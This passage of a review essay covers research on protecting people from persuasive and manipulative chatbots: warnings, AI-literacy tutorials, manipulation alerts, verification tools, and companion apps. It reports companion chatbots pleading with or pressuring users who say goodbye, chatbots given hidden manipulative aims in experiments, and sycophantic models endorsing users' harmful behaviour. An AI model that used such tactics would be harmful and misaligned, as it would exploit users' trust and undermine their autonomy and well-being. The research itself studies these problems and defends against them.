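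Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4% of those given no warning abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning. Participants who received the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, which is the same behaviour that makes forewarning useful against a misleading chatbot.

Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, these appealed to party loyalty. DiGiuseppe and Robison also gave one group a neutral caution that AI systems may be biased, and the chatbot corrected that group significantly more than people who had read the partisan warnings. A neutral warning may therefore interfere less with accurate persuasion. But Orchinik and Rand's warning also mentions manipulation, and nobody has tested it on a chatbot that is correcting a mistake.

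Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. Trust fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. They take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion.

The interval makes a large loss of trust unlikely, but the question was about AI in general, and people can keep the same general opinion of AI while discounting everything that one chatbot tells them. Findings also conflict on whether general trust predicts how easily someone changes their mind. A direct test would place the same warning before accurate and misleading conversations about questions with known answers, and compare how much people changed their minds in each. Orchinik and Rand recommend research on making people more discerning, as does *Train Yourself as an LLM*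 (2026), a study of lessons about AI.

### Familiar and dishonest notices

Participants in these experiments saw a notice before a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that disclosures may become less effective as users get used to them. This could be a bigger problem for general warnings, because text that appears above recipes, homework help and political advice doesn't help users identify which conversations call for caution. A notice shown only when a chatbot has been instructed to persuade would still identify those conversations after many encounters, provided that people kept reading it.

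A specific notice has a different weakness because it relies on the organisation running the chatbot to be honest about its aims, and the organisation has a reason not to be. People who saw the instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign that disclosed its aims would therefore lose persuasive power and goodwill, which it could keep by being dishonest unless someone caught it. Users who come to expect disclosures might even take a missing one as a sign that a chatbot is neutral.

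Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest following the EU's rules on political advertising, which require political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, these rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the rules do not cover chatbots.

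A general warning does not depend on the honesty of the chatbot's operator, because a teacher, a journalist or a public agency could give it. But Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before they started chatting, and someone who hears it at school may not remember it months later when a chatbot brings up housing policy.

### Transfer or a new defence?

In these experiments, the researchers gave people information about the chatbot, which makes the notices a new defence. They did not train anyone to judge pictures or news, or compare people who were already good at it with people who were bad at it, so the experiments do not show that media skills transfer to chatbots.

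Nobody taught the participants how to object to an argument, but once they learned that the chatbot had an aim, some may have defended themselves using what they already knew about advertisements and salespeople. If so, people with more of that knowledge should benefit more from the same warning.

An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to receive media literacy training, a warning, both in that order, or neither before they talk with a persuasive chatbot. If the training helped only those who also received a warning, that would suggest that people can use the skill in conversation but need a reminder. Similarly, the inoculation lesson on emotional manipulation improved people's judgement of truth only when combined with a prompt about accuracy.

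## Lessons about AI, live alerts and fact-checking during a chat

A one-off warning takes seconds to read, but people must then work out how to defend themselves. Researchers have also adapted more demanding defences to chatbots. Lessons on how language models work resemble media literacy training. Live alerts name manipulation techniques, as prebunking does, and fact-checking buttons let people verify an answer without leaving the chat.

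### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* reports a test of LLMimic, an online tutorial in which people play a language model going through the three training stages used to build a chatbot. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text, so players choose a likely continuation. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to answer questions from examples, so players imitate an example answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns which answers people prefer, so players pick the better of two acceptable replies. A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the error score that developers try to reduce, and a short explanation follows each question.

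The tutorial also covers persuasion. Players see gender stereotypes and manipulative dialogue in the first stage, produce persuasive messages about losing weight in the second, and learn in the third how a model can use emotion and personal details. Any protection could therefore come from understanding how models work or from having just thought about persuasion.

In the experiment, 274 American adults either played LLMimic for about 15 minutes or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked with one of three GPT-4o chatbots. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. The second, adapted from an OpenAI safety test called MakeMePay, tried to get money by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped people choose a New York hotel and favoured some hotels by marking them "Featured". The researchers told participants that no real money was involved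 but asked them to act as if it were.

| | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donated to the charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Paid the chatbot that had no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Chose the promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three scenarios | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for the scenario and participants' backgrounds, the researchers found that LLMimic multiplied the odds of successful persuasion by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a chatbot persuades 50% of people who have not had the lesson, the odds are 1. Multiplying them by 0.58 gives a success rate of 0.58 / 1.58, or about 37%, among people who have. The ends of the interval give rates of about 25% and just under 50%, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

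The evidence for any effect is borderline. The p-value is .045 in the main analysis and .053 in another analysis in the same paper. The overall gap of 11 points also slightly overstates the effect, because more of the LLMimic players happened to face the chatbot that people found easiest to refuse. Weighting each scenario by its total number of participants reduces the gap to about 9 points. None of the three scenarios showed a significant difference on its own.

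It is also unclear how the lesson would have worked. LLMimic players rated their AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 compared with 51.4 out of 70), but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups and did not predict persuasion. Neither self-rated literacy nor trust can therefore explain the effect. The questionnaire did not test people's actual knowledge, which could still have mattered. LLMimic players felt much more able to explain how developers train AI, but not clearly more able to notice or prevent its influence on their own decisions.

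The charity appeal is a rough test of whether the lesson made people more selective. Persuasion success fell by about 7 percentage points for the charity and 6 for the chatbot with no cause, and the researchers acknowledge that LLMimic may produce general resistance. The amounts people paid look more encouraging. Counting those who paid nothing, donations to the charity averaged about $50 per person after LLMimic and $47 after the video, while payments to the chatbot with no cause averaged about $11 after LLMimic and $20 after the video. However, only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot anything, and the money was imaginary.

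In the hotel scenario, LLMimic players rated the chatbot as more truthful, which the researchers also see as a sign of discernment. But that rating came from a question about whether they had enough information to make a decision. They had spent over two minutes longer with the chatbot than the video group had, which might explain why they felt better informed.

### A proposal to inoculate people against AI

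In LLMimic, as in the Bad News game, people learn how persuasion works by producing it. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes going further and basing AI literacy courses on inoculation, arguing that learners need to experience AI's failures in manageable doses. They start out impressed, then an AI mistake embarrasses or frustrates them, and they gradually learn when to accept an answer, check it or ask an expert.

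In one example from Komissarov's teaching, an AI praised a student's statistical method, but a classmate immediately spotted a basic error in it. The student then made a habit of asking the AI what was wrong with a piece of work before asking for its approval.

This proposal is an argument, not evidence that such courses work. Its example comes from an online course with 57 students, no comparison group and no validated measure of how well the students judged AI answers. Komissarov describes the approach as untested and admits that a teacher who knows the theory may be more likely to notice cases that fit it.

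Komissarov claims that telling people about AI's mistakes cannot replace the experience of being fooled. The claim relies on McGuire's finding that practice in refuting an attack protected a belief better than supportive arguments did. The comparison is loose because supportive arguments give reasons to hold a belief, while telling people that a chatbot may mislead them is closer to the warning McGuire called threat. Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion with a short text, so instruction alone can have some effect, though experience might add to it.

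A fair trial, as Komissarov describes it, would randomly assign people to lessons based on experience, ordinary instruction or no lesson, and later observe how they use AI. It would also test whether learning about one kind of failure helps with others. The LLMimic experiment can't show whether lessons based on experience work better than ordinary instruction, because its comparison group watched a video on a different subject. An ordinary lesson with the same content as LLMimic might have worked just as well.

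### Alerts that reveal the chatbot's plan

A lesson helps only if people remember to use it. Alerts can remind them during the conversation, as the barking dog did in the AI Watchdog experiment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a more detailed system, DISARM, with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim related to the topic, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions.

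About half the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explained the alerts. From then on, a small tag below each manipulative reply identified the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (flattery, for example), an explanation of how it might affect them, and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation, which the researchers modelled on a nutrition label.

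Belief in the statement the chatbot promoted rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points. The researchers had steered people toward topics on which their first ratings were low, so some of the rise in both groups may have been the usual drift of low ratings toward the middle of the scale. If so, DISARM removed more than 78% of the chatbot's real effect.

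DISARM also made people more suspicious of the chatbot. They rated its good intentions 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 in the group without alerts. Their intention to act on its advice was also lower (3.2 compared with 4.2).

Before writing each reply, the chatbot had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM based its alerts on those choices, whereas a real tool would have to detect the tactic and aim itself. The researchers chose this design to test the alerts separately from the accuracy of a detector.

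The researchers had first tried detection. Two of them and a language model labelled the same 100 replies using only the text. The two people agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of .35 to .49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with them was barely better than chance (.01 to .11), and the researchers abandoned the attempt.

The chatbot was also designed to manipulate people subtly. When 12 people tried an early version, it was often so obvious that they recognised its intent and had little reason to open the alerts. In the main experiment, the chatbot could not pursue the same hidden aim in two consecutive replies, dropped any tactic after three uses and backed off when the user resisted. These limits made the alerts more informative, but they would also make the manipulation harder for an ordinary detector to find.

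A tool without access to the plan could probably flag open flattery or false urgency but, like AI Watchdog, would probably raise some false alarms. Its only clue to a hidden aim would be the direction of the advice, and it would be least reliable with a chatbot that gave true facts from only one side.

It could still show a general notice, and such a notice may provide part of DISARM's benefit. In the second study by Orchinik and Rand, telling people the chatbot's aim added little to a general warning. The DISARM experiment tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so it cannot show how much protection would remain without the information from the plan.

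### How people pushed back

The researchers sorted all 1,927 messages from the people who used DISARM by kind of response. The table shows the main kinds and how each correlated with belief change. A positive correlation means that people who responded this way more often moved further toward the chatbot's position.

| Response | Share of messages | Example | Correlation with belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
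| Going along, or giving a short reply | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" | .28 |
| Disputing the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." | −.13 |
| Redirecting the chatbot or setting limits | 24.0% | "what are the other ways?" | −.13 |
| Expressing doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" | −.22 |
| Confronting its motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" | −.08 |

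People disputed the chatbot's statements roughly six times as often as they challenged its motives, even though DISARM gave them information about those motives. They asked for sources or proof, the response closest to what media literacy training teaches, in only 21 messages (about 1%). Others described circumstances that the advice did not fit, gave counterexamples or asked for something more specific.

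The correlations do not show that pushing back protected anyone, because a person who disagreed with the chatbot from the start would probably both object more and change their mind less. The researchers did not categorize the messages of people without alerts, so it is also unknown whether DISARM made objections more common. DISARM users went along with the chatbot in two out of five messages, yet their beliefs changed little on average. Some may have discounted the advice without arguing.

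### Checking an answer

Clicking a button to check an answer can be easier than writing a request for proof. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied this with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

Participants who talked with a more conversational version trusted it more. Liao and Sundar explain that the conversational style made people less likely to think of the version as a machine that lacks human judgement. This style can influence people without adding evidence for the claim, unlike the dense factual arguments of political chatbots.

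The researchers also varied how people could check the chatbot's answers. Some people saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was either optional or required to continue. The rest had no way to check within the chat. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it.

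People who clicked the optional button may already have been more doubtful than those who didn't, so their lower trust is weak evidence that checking changed their minds. The required button avoids this problem because everyone who saw it had to click it. But all the answers were false, so the experiment cannot show whether checking helped people tell true answers from false ones.

Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that prompts to verify did not make people more likely to check answers from AI search engines. People were more likely to check when they doubted the information, but less likely when its sources were highly credible. People may therefore be less likely to check a chatbot that cites respected organisations, even if it misrepresents those organisations.

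### Finding an outside source

Liao and Sundar gave people a ready-made way to check. Elsewhere, users have to find an independent source themselves, as in lateral reading.

Suppose someone having chemotherapy tells a chatbot about their nausea and asks whether ginger could replace some of their treatment. The reply might mix their symptoms and worries with a general claim about ginger, so a search for the whole reply would find nothing useful. The user has to pick out the claim that ginger can treat cancer, then look for a source such as a cancer charity or a medical review. This takes more skill than looking up the name of a news site.

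Even when people search the web to check a chatbot's answer, they may find the same mistake there. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked how 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave each person three correct and three incorrect answers. Participants could use any source, and a button on the page opened a web search.

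Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to visit these sites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and some questioned the chatbot instead. Links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited.

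The number of ordinary pages people visited did not predict whether they answered correctly. One likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. For example, the chatbot sometimes told people that Asian elephants were the first non-primate animals to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins were first, but the elephant study became more famous and several websites repeat the error. For each question, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. Aslett and colleagues described a similar danger with false news.

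People who often consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend this as a way to check. However, individuals did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than they usually did, so something else about these people may explain their higher scores. A second AI can also make the same mistake as the first if both rely on the same websites.

As in the health experiment, the chatbot's manner mattered. For half of the participants, it used emojis and friendly phrases such as "Amazing question!" This roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, although overall accuracy on those questions did not fall significantly. Only 7 of the 199 people mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and 4 of those 7 saw it as a reason for doubt.

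### Effort, duration and selectivity

The three defences place different demands on people, and their experiments leave different questions open.

| | What the user does | When researchers measured the effect | Test with accurate or harmless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMimic | Completes a 15-minute lesson before chatting | In the same session, soon after the lesson | Charity appeal, where persuasion also fell |
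| DISARM | Reads one notice and a tutorial, then opens alerts if they wish | Just after a chat with the alerts on | None |
| Verification button | Clicks to check an answer | Just after one answer | None |

None of these experiments shows protection lasting beyond a single session. This matters most for LLMimic, because people have to remember a lesson, while an alert or a button can appear in every conversation. But users may start to ignore alerts, and the DISARM paper recommends testing whether the effect fades with repeated use.

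The checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues is the best test of whether people reject only a chatbot's wrong answers, because half of the answers were right. People who trusted chatbots less did better when the chatbot was wrong but worse when it was right, so low trust brought no overall gain. When people thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its correct ones, and their overall accuracy fell slightly. A lesson that makes people call more photographs fake has the same problem.

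Results were more promising for people who rated their own knowledge of chatbots higher. They did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right, although the overall gain could be due to chance (p = .064). They did not check more often, so Yazan and colleagues suggest that they may have been better at judging what they found. The LLMimic experiment found no link between self-rated AI literacy and resistance to persuasion, but its participants were making decisions about donating money or choosing a hotel. Knowing how chatbots make factual errors may help more with a quiz question than with a request to donate.

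## Companion chatbots and influence without an argument

A chatbot can influence someone without arguing for anything. Companion chatbots, such as those on Replika and Character.AI, are AIs that people talk to repeatedly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Suppose a woman tells one about her day every evening, and after some months she phones her sister less often. The chatbot never suggested this, and no single conversation changed her mind. She had no claim to check, no manipulation technique to recognize and no argument to rebut.

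Companionship is still a minority use of chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

A companion chatbot could influence its user by pressing them to stay when they try to leave, agreeing with what they already think, drawing on what they have confided, or becoming something they would miss. Pressure to stay is the easiest of these to study because it happens at a specific moment.

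### Answering a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users said goodbye before closing the app in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. Companies that earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases have a reason to keep users talking when they are about to leave.

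De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and the second most common was to imply that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned.

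No real users were leaving in these 1,200 farewells, although the paper's abstract describes them as real. The rate of manipulation across all 1,200 replies, including those from Flourish, is 31%, not the 37% given in the abstract. On three of the apps the researchers talked with popular characters, so the rates partly depend on which characters they chose. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative replies come from developers' instructions or emerge from how companies train the models.

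An experiment then tested what such replies do. After a 15-minute chat with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 US adults sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

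| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Likelihood of quitting the app (readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user did not answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
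| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report the largest effect as up to 14 times more messages, but that ratio is high because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. In absolute terms, the hint at "one more thing" added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half.

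The comparison is also weak because a neutral goodbye closes the conversation, while the other replies invite an answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder for tomorrow, might also have kept people there for a few messages. No group received such a question, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of emotional pressure from the ordinary effect of leaving something unfinished.

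Still, judging by their ratings, people seemed to keep writing out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment or guilt. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. One person who had already said goodbye reassured the pleading chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

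It is harder to tell whether users felt manipulated, because the people who chatted with Jessie rated their anger, guilt, curiosity and enjoyment but not manipulation. People who only read the exchange rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but the hint at "one more thing" did not make them more likely to want to quit the app. The neutral reply they read was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some of them off and hidden a small difference. In the live chats, only 4% of the people who wrote again after the hint pushed back, compared with 33% of those the chatbot had pretended to grab.

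People therefore hardly resisted the reply that held them longest. They also didn't need to be attached to the chatbot for the tactic to work. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. This makes the tactic relevant to new users, but the studies cannot show how someone would respond to a companion they had talked with for a year.

### Agreeing with the user

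Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, is harder to notice than a plea to stay. Stanford (2026) describes a study that compared how AI models and humans answered people seeking advice. On general questions and on dilemmas from the forum Reddit, the models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than humans did. When users described harmful behaviour, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

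More than 2,400 people then chatted with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Some discussed dilemmas in which Reddit users had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the study released by Myra Cheng and colleagues in 2025, reports that people who talked with the sycophantic AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

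That preference removes the usual reason for caution. A reader may check a headline because it is surprising, but a chatbot that says "you had every right to be angry" tells the user nothing surprising. The reply is also hard to check because the user supplied all the facts and the other person in the quarrel is absent. Participants in the AI Watchdog experiment rarely flagged flattering replies.

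Even recognising sycophancy may not reduce trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a decision about a donation after talking with an AI, talking with another person or receiving no advice. On average, they judged the AI advisers to be more sycophantic than the human ones, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing.

Yet donations did not differ between the three groups, so trusting an adviser and finding it convincing did not lead people to make different choices with real money. This is good evidence that not every well-liked chatbot changes behaviour. It is weaker evidence about quarrels, where the user usually already has a strong view of who is to blame and the AI can strengthen it.

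### Confiding and taking advice

People tell chatbots things that would help anyone trying to influence them. In a poll for the price-comparison company Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), 17% of UK adults said they had told an AI something they had never told another person, as did 35% of those under 35. Their reasons included constant availability, privacy and the belief that a chatbot would not judge them. The poll also found that 18% of adults, and 40% of Generation Z, had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. These figures are self-reports from a commercial survey.

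The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the largest experiment on personal advice described here. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports its first stage, in which 2,302 people each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

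The trial later grew to 6,474 adults and added the models Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3 Pro. According to a Japanese news report, *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026), between 74.6% and 79.3% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. More than 65% did so even when the advice was high-stakes.

Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 79% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 55.4% of those who had only chatted about hobbies. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the figure by about 19 to 24 percentage points. There was no comparison group that received the same advice from a friend, and some people may have reported following advice to do what they already intended. Following the advice was not necessarily a mistake. In the first stage, an automated filter screened the replies. Human reviewers later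 judged only 0.09% of them potentially harmful, and the filter had replaced those before participants saw them.

The benefits were smaller than such compliance might suggest. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

People were slightly more likely to follow a chatbot's advice when it knew more about them. In the first stage, they followed the advice 77.7% of the time when the chatbot had their personal details and questionnaire answers, and 73.6% of the time when it didn't. The interval for the difference runs from just above zero to 8 points. Tailoring also made little difference to political persuasion, but a chatbot can learn much less about someone from 20 minutes with a questionnaire than from months of confidences.

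Luettgau and colleagues told all participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. Three-quarters still followed the advice. Because everyone received this warning, the trial cannot show whether it reduced compliance.

People don't accept everything an AI tells them, however. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. Users who ask for reasons can still judge those reasons, so the risk is greater when they stop asking.

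In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how often people leave such judgements to a chatbot, for instance by asking whether a relationship is right for them. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this kind of use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also built a tool that analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers. Many had not realised how much they relied on AI for these judgements, and they were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. Failing to notice this reliance is different from missing a manipulative message, because each question may have been reasonable on its own.

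### Weeks and months of use

Attachment takes time to form, so researchers have to follow people for longer than a single session. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days in a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

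On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot.

More worryingly, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, after adjustment for their levels at the start. Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. But participants chose how long to chat, so someone going through a break-up in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and become lonelier even if the chatting had no effect.

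The randomised comparisons are more reliable, but they may still be somewhat biased because the analysis adjusted for time spent chatting, which the assignments themselves affected. They show only small differences. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03) but less dependent (−0.06) than people who chose their own topics. People who used either of the chatbot's voices were slightly less lonely and dependent than those who used text, though these advantages shrank with heavy use.

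The conditions were also mild. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Their emotional dependence was low when the researchers first measured it, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The findings therefore apply better to ordinary adults doing a daily task than to people who have fallen in love with a chatbot.

For a related paper, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, both before and after 28 days of chatting. That paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), concludes that AI emotional support shifts these preferences even when people did not choose it. Its design closely matches that of Fang and colleagues, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

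*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI who had already been on the platform for over a month, then invited them to a second survey months later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people statistically accounted for the link. The researchers asked about time spent with others only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether the companion replaced human contact or whether people turned to it after losing that contact.

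An experiment that takes AI away can address this problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (coefficient −0.10, p = .03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

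Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. Some said that without AI they had asked other people for help with tasks. An assistant can thus reduce human contact without flattering its users, pleading with them or pretending to love them. Lessons about manipulation would not apply here, because there was no manipulation.

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-term experiments at the AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became more attached to moderately relationship-seeking AI than to any other version, including the most intense one. A user who expects a harmful companion to be openly clingy could overlook a more restrained one.

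Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of dependence in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding conversations that were purely role-play. These signs included deferring important judgements to the AI and having difficulty leaving. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only in 9.8% of the users' messages. Signs of harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of conversations.

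These percentages are not estimates of how many companion users come to harm, because the donors were volunteers and harm can occur without appearing in a chat. The histories were also often short, with a median of about two and a half hours among the 63 people whose transcripts had usable dates.

### What users gain

Companions also help some people. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research by De Freitas and others that found talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared short chatbot conversations with journaling on the same topics and found that the conversations improved people's well-being at the time. Nguyen and colleagues cite users who credit a companion with easing thoughts of suicide.

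These findings don't contradict the studies of heavy use. A single conversation can make someone feel better in the short term, while regular conversations can leave less time for friends. More chatting also doesn't always go with more loneliness. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness.

Chatbots help some people reconnect with others. In the Uswitch poll, 21% of users said they had opened up to friends and family more since turning to AI, while 16% said they had done so less. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, polling by the Social Market Foundation found that more than half of adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice considered it more helpful than their friends or family. Their judgement deserves some weight,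 though they may have less helpful friends than other people do, or may like being agreed with.

Attachment to a chatbot doesn't show that a person has been deceived. They may know exactly what the software is, value its company and have no false belief for a media lesson to correct. Nguyen and colleagues treat affection for an AI as potentially meaningful, and call reliance excessive only when it becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's independence.

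Companies can also offer companionship without pressuring people to stay. Flourish, a well-being app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative farewells in 200 attempts, so its users would need no skill to resist them. The true rate under these conditions was probably below 1.5%, based on the rule of thumb that the upper 95% limit is about 3 / n when an event never occurs in n attempts.

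### Which defences could apply

None of the experiments on farewells, daily chatting and personal advice compared users who had been trained or warned with users who had not. Any protection that media skills might offer against companion chatbots is therefore inferred from how those skills work.

Skills in spotting synthetic images and judging headlines help little here, because companionship involves no disputed pictures or news claims. Prebunking is more relevant. A chatbot that says "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" withholds information to keep the user in the chat, much as a clickbait headline withholds it to get clicks. Someone who has learned to recognise that trick in a news feed might recognise it in a chat. They would also have to act on it, and readers in the farewell study rated this reply as manipulative but did not want to leave the app.

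People may have more useful knowledge from their own relationships. After the farewell experiment, some participants compared the chatbot on Reddit to possessive former friends and partners. This untaught persuasion knowledge seems to have helped them recognise pleading and coercion. Users who also know that an app earns more when people stay may see a commercial motive and hear "please don't leave" as a sales technique.

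Counterarguing is less promising with companion chatbots. A warning can lead people to object more to a political chatbot, but a companion that listens sympathetically makes no argument to object to. Users could instead ask the companion for criticism, as Komissarov's student learned to do. They could ask, for example, how a quarrel looked to the other person. A rule to close the app after saying goodbye would work without the user having to judge whether the chatbot's reply was manipulative.

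Warnings are especially hard to make effective here. A user who learns about the company's motives from a notice may distrust the company but remain fond of the character. The user must also weigh one warning against many evenings when the chatbot was kind and nothing bad happened. A trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (2024) gives this concern some support, though it did not involve companions. Telling people about the risks of AI did not affect their trust in it, while using the chatbot influenced their attitudes more.

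In *Chatbot Companionship*, light users who were wary of AI had the lowest levels of problematic use. This does not show that making someone wary would protect them, because people who are wary, or who already have enough company, may never become heavy users.

A record of past use may help more with gradual dependence than a warning about the next message. Cheng and colleagues built a tool that showed people a pattern they could not see in any one conversation. Their dissatisfaction suggests a reason to change, but it does not measure whether they did.

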